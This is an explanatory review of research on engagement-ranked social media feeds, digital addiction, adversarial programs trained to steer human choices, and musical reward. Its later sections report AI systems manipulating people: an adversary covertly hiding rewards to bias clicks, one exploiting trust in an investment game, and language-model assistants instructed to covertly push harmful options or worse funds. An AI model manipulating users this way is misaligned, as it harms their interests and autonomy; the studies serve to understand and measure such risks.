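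Switching X users from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised an index of their self-reported engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people differ, and psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 82% said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Switching users from the ranked feed to the chronological one lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

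### What the ranking promotes

Data on what people share suggest that hostile posts spread well. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that mentioning opponents mattered much more than emotional language. The paper also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that a Facebook research team had warned the company in 2018 that its "algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". But people who follow angry accounts will see angry posts in any feed, so data on sharing cannot by themselves show what the ranking adds.

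Milli and colleagues audited Twitter to isolate the effect of its ranking algorithm. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users through a site for paid online work. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and hid them from view. At the same time, the team fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also answered questions about its slant and how it made them feel about each side.

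The differences between the ranked tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations, were as follows.

| Outcome | Effect of ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by readers, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
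| Readers' opinion of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Using the language model GPT-4 to rate the content of the same tweets produced broadly similar results, so the finding does not depend on oversensitive readers.

The last two rows concern whether users endorse what the ranking shows them. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the ranked ones. But they wanted the political tweets the algorithm chose less than the political tweets they would have seen without it, even though the algorithm as a whole kept them on Twitter for longer. This is hard to explain if engagement accurately reflects what people want, though it doesn't establish the broader claim that engagement ranking shows people what they hate.

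The audit has some weaknesses. It asked about every tweet, whereas real users scroll past many. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The comparison may also understate the algorithm's total effect, because people find accounts to follow in their ranked feeds, and tweets from those accounts then appear in their chronological feeds.

A later audit suggests why the posts people engage with differ from those they endorse. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected feeds from 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They asked the participants about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and social order, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. They compared each person's ranking of the values with how often the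 values appeared in posts from followed accounts, and with how strongly the algorithm promoted them. They used rank correlations, where 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed.

The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from followed accounts, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. It was −0.15 for the algorithm's choices among those posts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and the Republican figure was slightly positive in a repeat of the study. The correlations are weak and concern values in general, so someone who ranks tradition low might still be glad to see a particular post about it.

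Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to hardly did, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply in order to object. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded, but X's published code had given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that ratio, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total weight if all other engagement counted as likes.

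That would be a real-world case of the annoying post that outranks a likeable one because it draws more replies. But the evidence is thin. The team had only 961 labelled acts of engagement from 149 people, which implies about 65 replies, and they say the explanation still needs a causal test.

### Ranking by what people say they want

If engagement is a poor guide to what people endorse, a platform could instead rank posts by what users say they want to see. Milli and colleagues tried this on the tweets they had already collected. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. They then built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random.

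Tweets in the new feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those in Twitter's engagement ranking, and readers' own emotions differed in the same way. The new feed was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common in both feeds. The new feed did not significantly change how people felt about either side, compared with the engagement ranking. People apparently object to hostility mainly when it is aimed at them, so a feed ranked by what they say they want might become both more pleasant and more one-sided.

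The test was harsh in some respects, because it could draw on only about twenty tweets per person. Half of those were chosen for engagement, so a civil tweet from the other side may not have been available. Tweets could also receive only three possible scores, so many tied. When the team broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, the feed became much less hostile without giving people more content from their own side.

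Survey answers are scarce, so many platforms train models to predict them and add those predictions to the ranking, but engagement still counts most. Milli and colleagues re-ranked Twitter feeds by stated preference but never deployed that ranking, so their study shows how the content would change but not whether people would use Twitter less or be happier with it. A stronger test would re-rank live feeds this way for months.

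### Whether ranking changes its users

Guess and colleagues found that moving people to a chronological feed in 2020 changed what they saw but did not detectably change their political attitudes or polarisation. The algorithm could still have affected their politics before the switch, because those effects may not fade when it is turned off. Many people nonetheless took the result to mean that the algorithm had no political effect.

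Gauthier and colleagues studied X users, some of whom had not been on the ranked feed before. Seven weeks with the algorithm moved these people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these attitudes in people who had already been using it.

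The accounts people follow may explain this. X's algorithm promoted posts by conservatives and political activists, and demoted posts by news organisations. People newly exposed to it were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts they would keep seeing after returning to the chronological feed. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in those of people who had not. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 3 to 15 points, but its direction is consistent with this explanation.

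The other possibility is that the two groups already differed. Users had to choose the chronological feed because it was not the default, and those who did were older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics and got similar results, but they could not match them on traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

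It is also uncertain how much of the conservative shift comes from engagement optimisation. X's owner, Elon Musk, could have wanted the feed to favour conservative content, and Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend on an owner's preferences. But an earlier study they cite found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, before Musk owned the company.

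In the simulations of user tampering, the recommender changed users in whatever way led to more clicks later. On X, ranking changed some users' opinions and the accounts they followed, but Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether those changes made users more likely to engage, or whether the algorithm had learned to produce them. The experiment therefore supports the claim that ranking can change users, but does not show whether it changes them because doing so increases engagement.

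A more targeted experiment changed users' exposure to hostile political posts instead of the whole algorithm. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day study of 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation, and the team counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. After three days without changes, a browser extension began to re-rank people's feeds as they loaded. It moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group, which cut exposure by 91%, and inserted extra ones for another, which raised exposure by 23%. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

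At the end, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw less hostility were 2.1 points warmer than their controls, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate this to roughly three years of change in American partisan feeling, though it is a small shift on a 100-point scale. Still, it took only a week, and three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. In short surveys inside the feed, participants also reported about 5 points less anger when they saw less hostility and 5 points more when they saw more of it. The effect on emotions had gone by the final survey.

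Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on hostility between parties from switching X's whole algorithm on or off. This is compatible with the result from Piccardi and colleagues, who removed nearly all hostile posts, because a chronological feed can still contain many of them. Piccardi and colleagues also recruited only people whose feeds contained a minimum amount of political content, and ran their study during an election campaign.

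Re-ranking had no statistically significant effect on time spent, posting, liking or sharing, which is encouraging for anyone who wants platforms to show less hostility. But the experiment was too small to rule out a drop in engagement. The share of posts that people reposted fell from 0.74% to 0.46% when hostility went down and rose from 0.52% to 1.07% when it went up, differences that would matter a great deal to a platform if they were real.

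### How use can rise while welfare falls

None of these experiments directly measures whether a longer session leaves the user better or worse off. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* models a user with a reflective and an impulsive part, and shows when a longer session would help or harm that user.

After each item there is a probability $q$ that the reflective part still has something to gain from the session. While it does, an average item is worth $\bar v$ to it. Whatever else the user could be doing is worth $W$ per item. Once the reflective part has had enough, the user would like to leave, but with probability $p$ each item hooks the impulsive part, and the user goes on to the next one. That makes $p$ the moreishness of the content. The expected number of items in a session, $T$, and its expected net value to the reflective part, $S$, are

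$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session that the user wants and the second covers the overrun. The overrun adds to the length but subtracts from the value, because the user gets nothing from the extra items and gives up $W$ for each. If the value would be negative, the reflective part decides not to open the app.

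Suppose an average item is worth 2, the alternative is worth 1, and $q$ is 0.8. The platform then makes its content more moreish without improving it.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 0 (the user quits) |

As $p$ falls to 0.8, sessions get longer, which a platform that measures session length would count as an improvement. The user then abruptly goes "cold turkey". The longest session occurs just before that point, at $p = 0.83$, and is worth nothing to the user.

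The platform could instead have reached eight items by making content that stays interesting for longer. With $q$ at 0.875 and $p$ at 0, a session also averages eight items but is worth 8 to the user instead of 2. An A/B test that measures average session length would give the same result for both changes.

Gripping content is often good content, so moreishness is not always bad. If each 0.1 increase in moreishness also raises an average item's value by 0.08, the user in this example does best at $p = 0.5$, with six items worth 6 in total. A platform that maximises session length would raise $p$ to about 0.9, where the session lasts nearly 14 items and is again worth nothing.

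Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy but misreads the data. Better intentions would therefore not fix the problem unless the company also changed what it measured. But the model does not show where real platforms lie in the table. Finding that out requires measuring how much of their use people would rather do without.

### Measuring unwanted use

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) report an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists define addiction, a contested term, as a combination of habit formation, in which use today increases the desire to use tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. They tested for each with a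 separate randomised treatment.

To test for habits, researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three after that. This suggests that habits played a part, because otherwise use should have returned to normal when the payments ended.

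To test self-control, some participants received a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override it immediately. People who always use an app as much as they intend have no reason to want such a tool. Yet 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end, without being paid to do so. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

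The best-known result, that self-control problems cause 31% of use, comes from putting these findings into a model. Allcott and colleagues assume that the limit tool removed self-control problems completely, so the direct effect of those problems is 22 minutes of use a day. Using less today also weakens tomorrow's habit, so the reduction would grow over time, reaching 48 minutes a day in the model's long-run estimate. More than half of that estimate therefore depends on how the model extrapolates habits, including its assumption that they decay at a constant rate. Most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave larger figures, as did reweighting the sample to resemble the country's population.

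*Digital addiction*, a 2026 policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, shows that self-control problems affect people's phone use unevenly. They account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. The average of 48 minutes a day therefore describes most people poorly.

The paid group's overall well-being score rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. Changes in happiness, anxiety and depression were not significant. The brief estimates that overuse costs Americans about $20 billion a year. It also cites estimates that a single platform is worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to its American users, so people can overuse a product and still gain a lot from it.

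The brief reanalyses the 2020 experiment, and no independent team appears to have replicated the 31% estimate. The 2020 data also predate much of the growth of short-video feeds, which might have raised the share. Related studies find that small obstacles can have large effects. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes a field experiment with 280 people using One Sec, an app that inserts a short wait before another app opens and offers a chance to back out. Openings fell by 57% over six weeks. This supports the idea that much use is impulsive, but the study counted openings rather than minutes, so it can't be used to check the 31% estimate.

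More importantly for the question of AI, the 2020 experiment did not vary how feeds were ranked, and people also report self-control problems with television, email and unhealthy food. Some of the 48 minutes may come from algorithms that have learned what keeps people scrolling, and some from having a phone within reach. An experiment could separate these causes by randomly assigning people ranked or chronological feeds and comparing how much each group wants to limit its own use. Allcott and colleagues call for similar research to distinguish features people would choose in advance to keep from features they would rather be without.

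### Whether people leave what they regret

Defenders of engagement ranking usually argue that platforms care about retention, meaning whether people are still using the product months later. They say a trick may get a click, but people abandon products they regret using, so a company that optimises for retention will end up giving users what they value.

Giving people more of what they say they want may sometimes make them stay on a platform. In the two-part model, users quit when visits stop being worthwhile. Milli and colleagues also cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that adding survey answers to a ranking can improve retention.

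Before their audit, Milli and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict that the ranked tweets would leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, since Twitter tests its algorithms for retention. Readers felt happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. Their prediction was the only one of the audit's five main hypotheses that the data did not support. The result counts against the defence but does not refute it, since people might value a feed that upsets them, as they value sad films.

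The bigger difficulty is that retention is a very weak test of how much users benefit. In the table above, a user who gets 1 from a session comes back as reliably as one who gets 5. The platform can infer from retention only that the user expects to be better off visiting than not.

Even that expectation can be wrong. People in the 2020 phone experiment repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the apps, by about 6 minutes a day, despite a reminder of their recent use. The error is only 4%, so most people do not misjudge their use badly. Habit matters more. People who were paid to cut down for three weeks used the apps less for at least six weeks afterwards, so their past use had been part of what brought them back. Retention figures include habitual use whether or not people welcome the habit.

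People may also stay on a platform because everyone else has. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which college students' answers about TikTok and Instagram had financial consequences. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, the students benefited from the platforms. When the economists included the harm that a popular platform does to people who aren't on it, they found that the platforms left students worse off overall, and that some active users would have preferred the platform not to exist.

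As an invented example, suppose that being on the platform is worth −2 to a student, being the only one not on it is worth −5, and a world without it is worth 0. The student is 3 better off staying than leaving alone. If all students had these values, none would leave, even though each would be 2 better off if the platform disappeared. College students may dread being left out more than most people do, so the result might not hold for older users. The result also doesn't implicate ranking in particular, since a popular platform with a chronological feed could trap people in the same way.

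## A program trained to steer people's choices through rewards

The experiments on X could not show whether its ranking algorithm had learned to change users or changed them by accident. In a laboratory, researchers can train a program to steer people and then count how often it succeeds. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan did this for three simple tasks in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They call the program an adversary and tested it on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online work.

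### Training against a model of people

A program that learns by trial and error needs more practice than people can give it. Dezfouli and colleagues trained some versions of their adversary for up to 900,000 steps, so they used a simulated person for the training and brought in real people only at the end. The method has three stages:

1. They record people doing the task under ordinary conditions. They then fit a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, to predict each person's next choice.
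2. They freeze that network and let the adversary practise on it. The adversary decides what the simulated person sees or earns, and gets a reward of its own whenever the simulated person does what the researchers want.
3. They run the trained adversary on new people. The network now follows each real person's choices and passes its summary to the adversary, which uses it to pick the next move.

The network in the first stage learns by minimising

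$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log \pi_t^n(a_t^n)$$

where $\pi_t^n(a_t^n)$ is the probability it gave to the choice that person $n$ actually made on turn $t$. A choice it considered 80% likely adds 0.22 to the total, and one it considered 20% likely adds 1.61, so confident mistakes cost the most.

Dezfouli and colleagues report in their supplement that these networks had only ten, eight and three units in the three tasks. They kept the networks small partly because an adversary may push people into situations that never come up in ordinary play, where a larger network's predictions could be badly wrong.

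### Choosing between two squares

The task most relevant to reward learning has 100 turns. On each turn, the participant clicks one of two squares and sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary sets which squares will pay before each click. It is trained to get the participant to click one of the squares, the target, as often as possible.

The program could easily steer people towards the target square by rewarding only clicks on that square, so it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session. Someone who clicked the same square every time would earn 25 cents, whichever square they chose.

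Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to 484 people from an earlier study and tested the adversary on 157 new ones. The new participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if nothing favoured either square. The figure was 76.4% when the adversary was tested on the simulated person. The researchers suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed.

The adversary worked mainly by hiding the non-target square's rewards. Participants saw the result only for the square they clicked, so they learned nothing from a reward on the one they didn't click. Under the prediction-error rule, a square's expected value $V$ changes only when the person clicks it. The adversary therefore tended to put rewards on the target when the person was likely to click it, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to click that one.

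Suppose the adversary places all 25 of the other square's rewards on turns when the person has a 5% chance of clicking it. The person would find about one of them. If the rewards were scattered at random and the person clicked that square 30% of the time, they would find seven or eight.

In one simulated session, the adversary first rewarded the target several times in a row, then only occasionally once the habit had formed, which saved rewards for later. When the simulated person chose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Another simulated person tended to try the other square, find nothing and go straight back to the target, so the adversary learned to put a reward on the other square just after each failed visit.

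People steered by the program keep returning to one side because they have found more rewards there, which is not foolish. The program covertly influences what they learn by controlling which evidence they collect, but this need not involve craving or greater pleasure.

The tactics also depended on how people learn. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a separate adversary against Q-learning, the textbook algorithm that the simulated political recommender also used, and then tested each adversary against the other's opponent. The table shows the share of target choices in simulation.

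| Adversary trained on | Playing a model of Q-learners | Playing a model of people |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Each adversary lost most of its advantage when it faced the opponent the other had been trained against. Tactics that work on hand-programmed users may therefore have little effect on real ones, which is another reason for caution about the simulated recommenders. But platforms have logs of real behaviour, and clicks from 484 people were enough to develop effective tactics here.

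### Timing and trust

The other two tasks show that the method is not limited to handing out rewards. In one, participants pressed the space bar for a common "go" signal and held back for a rare "no-go" signal. The adversary ordered the 350 signals, 90% of which had to be "go", to cause as many mistakes as possible. It received no information about how the person was responding.

Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to 770 people who saw the signals in random order, then tested the adversary on 139 others. This second group made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 in the random-order group. The adversary moved "no-go" signals towards the end, when people make more mistakes, but kept them spread out because a cluster would have made people more careful. The effect is small and concerns attention more than reward, and the researchers excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors.

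The last task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, the participant received 20 units of money and could send some or all of it to the adversary. The experimenter tripled this amount, and the adversary returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. If the participant sent all 20 and the adversary returned half, each ended the round with 30. If the adversary returned nothing, it kept 60 and the participant had none.

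The network learned from the choices of 232 people who had played against random repayments. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, played 209 new people and earned significantly more than random repayment did. It repaid generously at first, even when people sent little, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to make the two sides' earnings equal. Playing with 155 people, it left a smaller gap in earnings than either random repayment or the profit-seeking adversary.

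The method was the same for both adversaries, and only the objective differed. The method could presumably also be used with session length as the objective, though Dezfouli and colleagues did not try that.

### Choice engineering

The two-square task came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They wanted to know whether choice architecture or choice engineering is better at influencing people. Choice architecture, better known as nudging, uses psychological rules of thumb, while choice engineering optimises a mathematical model of how people choose.

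Entrants had to bias people towards one of two options over 100 turns, again with exactly 25 rewards on each option. They submitted a fixed sequence of rewards in the static track and code that could react to each choice in the dynamic track. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, each of whom faced only one entry.

Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), a university account of the organisers' results, reports that choice engineering won. The best schedule came from CATIE, a model by the psychologists Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev that combines several tendencies, such as following trends and repeating the last choice. This schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning and on intuition.

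*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes RaCaS, a program that got people to choose the target 69.8% of the time. Its two versions beat the best static schedule by about 5 percentage points, which puts that schedule at roughly 65%. The best entry overall was a dynamic one based on intuition, so any case for engineering over intuition has to rest on the static track, and it is weak there too. In *Behind RaCaS*, an informal account, the team reports that their own intuitive static schedule reached about 64%, which was not significantly different from the winner.

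RaCaS relies on the idea that people like patterns. It first rewards every second click on the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, before the gaps shorten again. If the person tries the other option, the pattern pauses until they commit to the target again. RaCaS places most of the other option's rewards on turns when the target is also due to give one, so someone following the pattern will choose the target and miss them. Any left over come at the end.

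Shani-Narkiss and colleagues take the result as evidence that people value regularity for its own sake, and that models based only on reward learning may be incomplete. But RaCaS also hid rewards, so the other option gave a reward less often when people tried it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate these possible causes. Testing a version that hid rewards equally well but had no pattern would help separate them.

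Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, which was trained by reinforcement learning without any theory of psychology, reached 70%. It did about as well as RaCaS, the strategy that beat every entry in the competition, on the same task but with different participants.

The competition also gives some idea of how the steering affected people's earnings. People facing RaCaS earned about 25 cents in bonuses, no more than they would have expected from clicking at random. Those who split their clicks fairly evenly earned 28 cents, and the rest earned 24.6. Part of this difference may be because some people paid more attention than others, but people who stuck to the target missed rewards on the other side, especially near the end.

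A loss of three or four cents hardly matters, and people might think harder if more were at stake. They might equally think less while scrolling, when no single choice seems to matter. The squares were also meaningless, so participants had no existing preference for the adversary to overcome, unlike people choosing between a video and sleep. The main result in both studies is a count of clicks, which cannot show whether people enjoyed the target more or would have wanted it the next day.

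Unlike the adversary, real platforms don't have to reward two options equally, and they can collect data on a person for years. But they have less control over the rewards themselves, because they can choose which video to show and when, not whether someone will find it rewarding.

### Language models as subjects and adversaries

The obvious way to strengthen the method is to replace the tiny network with a better model of people. Centaur, a general model of human choice, looks like a candidate. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested whether Centaur could replace human participants, and found that it predicted people's next choices about as well as a specialised model in a task where the better option changes without warning. But when Centaur had to make all the choices itself, some runs never adapted to the change. An adversary is trained on choices the model makes itself, so good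 predictions alone would not make Centaur a safe substitute for people.

Ordinary language models may be worse stand-ins for people when training an adversary. In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the adversary method on four of them, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. Before any adversary was involved, three of the four explored briefly and then settled on whichever option first gave a reward, while people kept switching. Those models are now old, but an adversary trained on them would have learned to exploit a rigidity that people don't share.

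In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) found that an AI assistant trained against a model of human trust, fitted to data from people, could lower student teams' scores in a trivia game.

Researchers have also used language models as the adversary. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed hypothetical decisions with an AI assistant. Some assistants had instructions to covertly push a harmful option. In emotional dilemmas, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with these assistants and 12.8% with a neutral one. In financial decisions, the figure was about 60%, compared with either 28% or 36% for the neutral assistant (the paper gives both). Adding a list of established psychological tactics to the instructions made little difference to how often people switched.

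In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot promoting the worse fund reduced the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. Presenting it as a bank's chatbot and disclosing its interest did not weaken the effect.

These effects are large, but they come from conversations in which participants could examine what the chatbot told them. People clicking squares had no argument to assess. Sabour and colleagues' assistants also followed instructions, whereas Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary had learned its tactics from people's responses.

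### Posting for likes

An adversary of this kind would be of little use on social media unless people there learned from rewards. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether they do, using more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half of the people were on Instagram, and the rest posted pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening.

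Like the model that Turner and colleagues fitted to Twitter posts, theirs comes from research on lever-pressing animals. Posting again quickly takes effort, but waiting means going without likes. In the standard form of this trade-off, waiting a time $\tau$ between posts costs

$$\frac{C}{\tau} + \bar R\,\tau$$

where $C$ is how much the person minds the effort and $\bar R$ is the average rate of reward they have come to expect. The cost is lowest at $\tau = \sqrt{C/\bar R}$. With $C = 4$ and $\bar R = 1$, the best wait is 2 days, and if $\bar R$ rises to 4, it falls to 1 day. The model does not assume that people calculate this. They adjust their pace after each post, according to whether it brought more or less than they expected.

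For about 70% of Instagram users, this model explained the timing of posts better than assuming that each user posted at a constant pace. People waited 18% less time between posts, a difference of about eight hours, when their estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference was between 8% and 18%. Some people hardly responded to likes.

A model that assumes a constant pace is easy to outperform, since anyone's activity varies. Lindström and colleagues' model also did better than several stronger alternatives, including one based on how animals forage. Turner and colleagues' later results support the basic finding, but their best models also included habit, which Lindström and colleagues' model leaves out. Earlier research was mixed. In one study that Lindström and colleagues cite, people whose posts were rated badly later wrote worse posts, whereas learning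 theory predicts better ones.

Other causes could also explain data of this kind. Someone on holiday may post more often and get more likes because the pictures are better. To test cause and effect, Lindström and colleagues had 176 people post memes on an imitation social network for 25 minutes. The researchers controlled the likes, which appeared to come from other users. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, and the order varied between people. Participants waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

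The experiment shows that likes can change how often people post, at least briefly. It does not show that people enjoyed posting more or came to post more than they wanted to, and Lindström and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether heavy use is addictive. The number of likes was random within each half, so the experiment did not test a program that times likes to each person's behaviour, as the adversary timed its smiley faces. Such a program might have a larger effect.

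## Music chosen or generated to maximise pleasure

Music is a good test of whether a system can act on the reward response directly, without persuasion. Many people count music among their strongest pleasures, yet an instrumental melody contains no claims that could persuade them to enjoy it. A chatbot that talks someone into a worse fund, by contrast, gives them reasons, even if they are bad ones. The test is imperfect because lyrics can contain claims and a song can please by bringing back a memory.

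### Dopamine before and during the peak

Much of the research relies on chills, the goosebumps or shivers down the spine that can accompany intense musical pleasure. Listeners can press a button when they feel chills, so researchers know when the pleasure peaked.

*Music Enjoyment in Hearing Loss*, a 2026 review, draws on a 2011 experiment that tracked dopamine while people had chills from music. Participants brought instrumental pieces that reliably gave them chills, and each person's favourites served as neutral music for someone else. The researchers injected a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for the same receptors, so less of the tracer binds when the brain releases more dopamine. Binding was 6 to 9% lower with favourite music than with neutral music in several parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that is central to reward.

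That scan is too slow to show when the brain released dopamine, so the researchers played the same music to the same people in a second scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen over seconds. In the 15 seconds before a chill, activity rose mainly in the caudate, the upper part of the striatum. At the chill, it rose in the nucleus accumbens, which is lower in the striatum. People who had more chills released more dopamine in the caudate, and people who reported more pleasure released more in the nucleus accumbens.

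These listeners were very unusual, since no more than ten of the 217 people who answered the advertisement passed the screening. The scans also can't show whether the dopamine caused the pleasure or only came with it.

*Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (2019) reports an experiment that used drugs to test whether dopamine has a causal role in musical pleasure. In three sessions, 27 healthy people listened to music after taking levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine; risperidone, which blocks dopamine's effects; or a placebo. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which they had taken. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased both people's pleasure in the music and their motivation for it, and risperidone reduced both.

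The drug study's result is hard to reconcile with the evidence, mostly from rats, that dopamine drives wanting and has little to do with liking. Rodríguez-Fornells, one of the study's researchers, acknowledges this conflict and suggests that dopamine may have additional roles in people, particularly for abstract pleasures. Anticipation may be part of what people enjoy in music, since a listener spends most of a piece waiting for what comes next. If so, wanting and liking may be harder to separate in music than in food.

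PsyPost's *Listening to the music you love* quotes the study's first author, Laura Ferreri, on the limits of the result: "We cannot conclude that taking dopamine will increase your musical pleasure."

### Surprise, up to a point

Listeners constantly guess what the next note will be, and their enjoyment depends partly on how those guesses turn out. To measure this, researchers train a statistical model on a large collection of music and have it give every note a probability $p$, based on the notes before it. Ueno and Shimada (2024), in *Neural Mechanism of Musical Pleasure Induced by Prediction Errors*, give the standard formula:

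$$\text{surprise} = -\log_2 p$$

A note with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise score of 1, and a note with a probability of 1/32 has a score of 5. Uncertainty is the average surprise of the possible next notes, weighted by their probabilities, so it is high when many continuations are plausible.

Gold, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*, played 50 real melodies to 24 people in a scanner, each for about 30 seconds on a synthesised flute. Listeners moved a joystick to show how much they liked the music. They preferred melodies that combined low uncertainty with high surprise, which break a confident expectation, or high uncertainty with low surprise, which confirm a tentative one. Gold and colleagues think both combinations are rewarding because they teach the listener something about the music. Activity in the lower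 striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, depended on the same combination of uncertainty and surprise.

Another team had studied chords from American pop songs. Gold and colleagues say in their summary that this team found the same pattern, but in their introduction they say it found the reverse. Ueno and Shimada report that the team found the same pattern.

A positive reward prediction error means that things went better than expected. Musical surprise is different, because a wrong note is very surprising but may sound horrible. Gold and colleagues' group connected the two in an earlier experiment, in which people chose between colours that made a piece of music more or less likely to end pleasantly. Activity in the nucleus accumbens followed the prediction error, as it does when the reward is money or juice.

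Listeners like music more as it becomes more complex, but only up to a point, after which they like it less. Making a melody ever stranger therefore would not create a superstimulus in the way that enlarging an egg may for an oystercatcher. A system that simply increased one quality, such as complexity, would go past the level listeners like most.

### Listeners who feel little or nothing

Some people get no pleasure from music. *Understanding why music is not rewarding for everyone*, from UBneuro, the University of Barcelona's neuroscience institute, describes this condition, specific musical anhedonia, in a small group of people who hear normally and enjoy other things. The Hearing Review's *Research reveals why some people don't enjoy music* attributes it to a disconnection between the brain's hearing and reward networks. People with the condition can presumably recognise a sad song without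 being moved by it.

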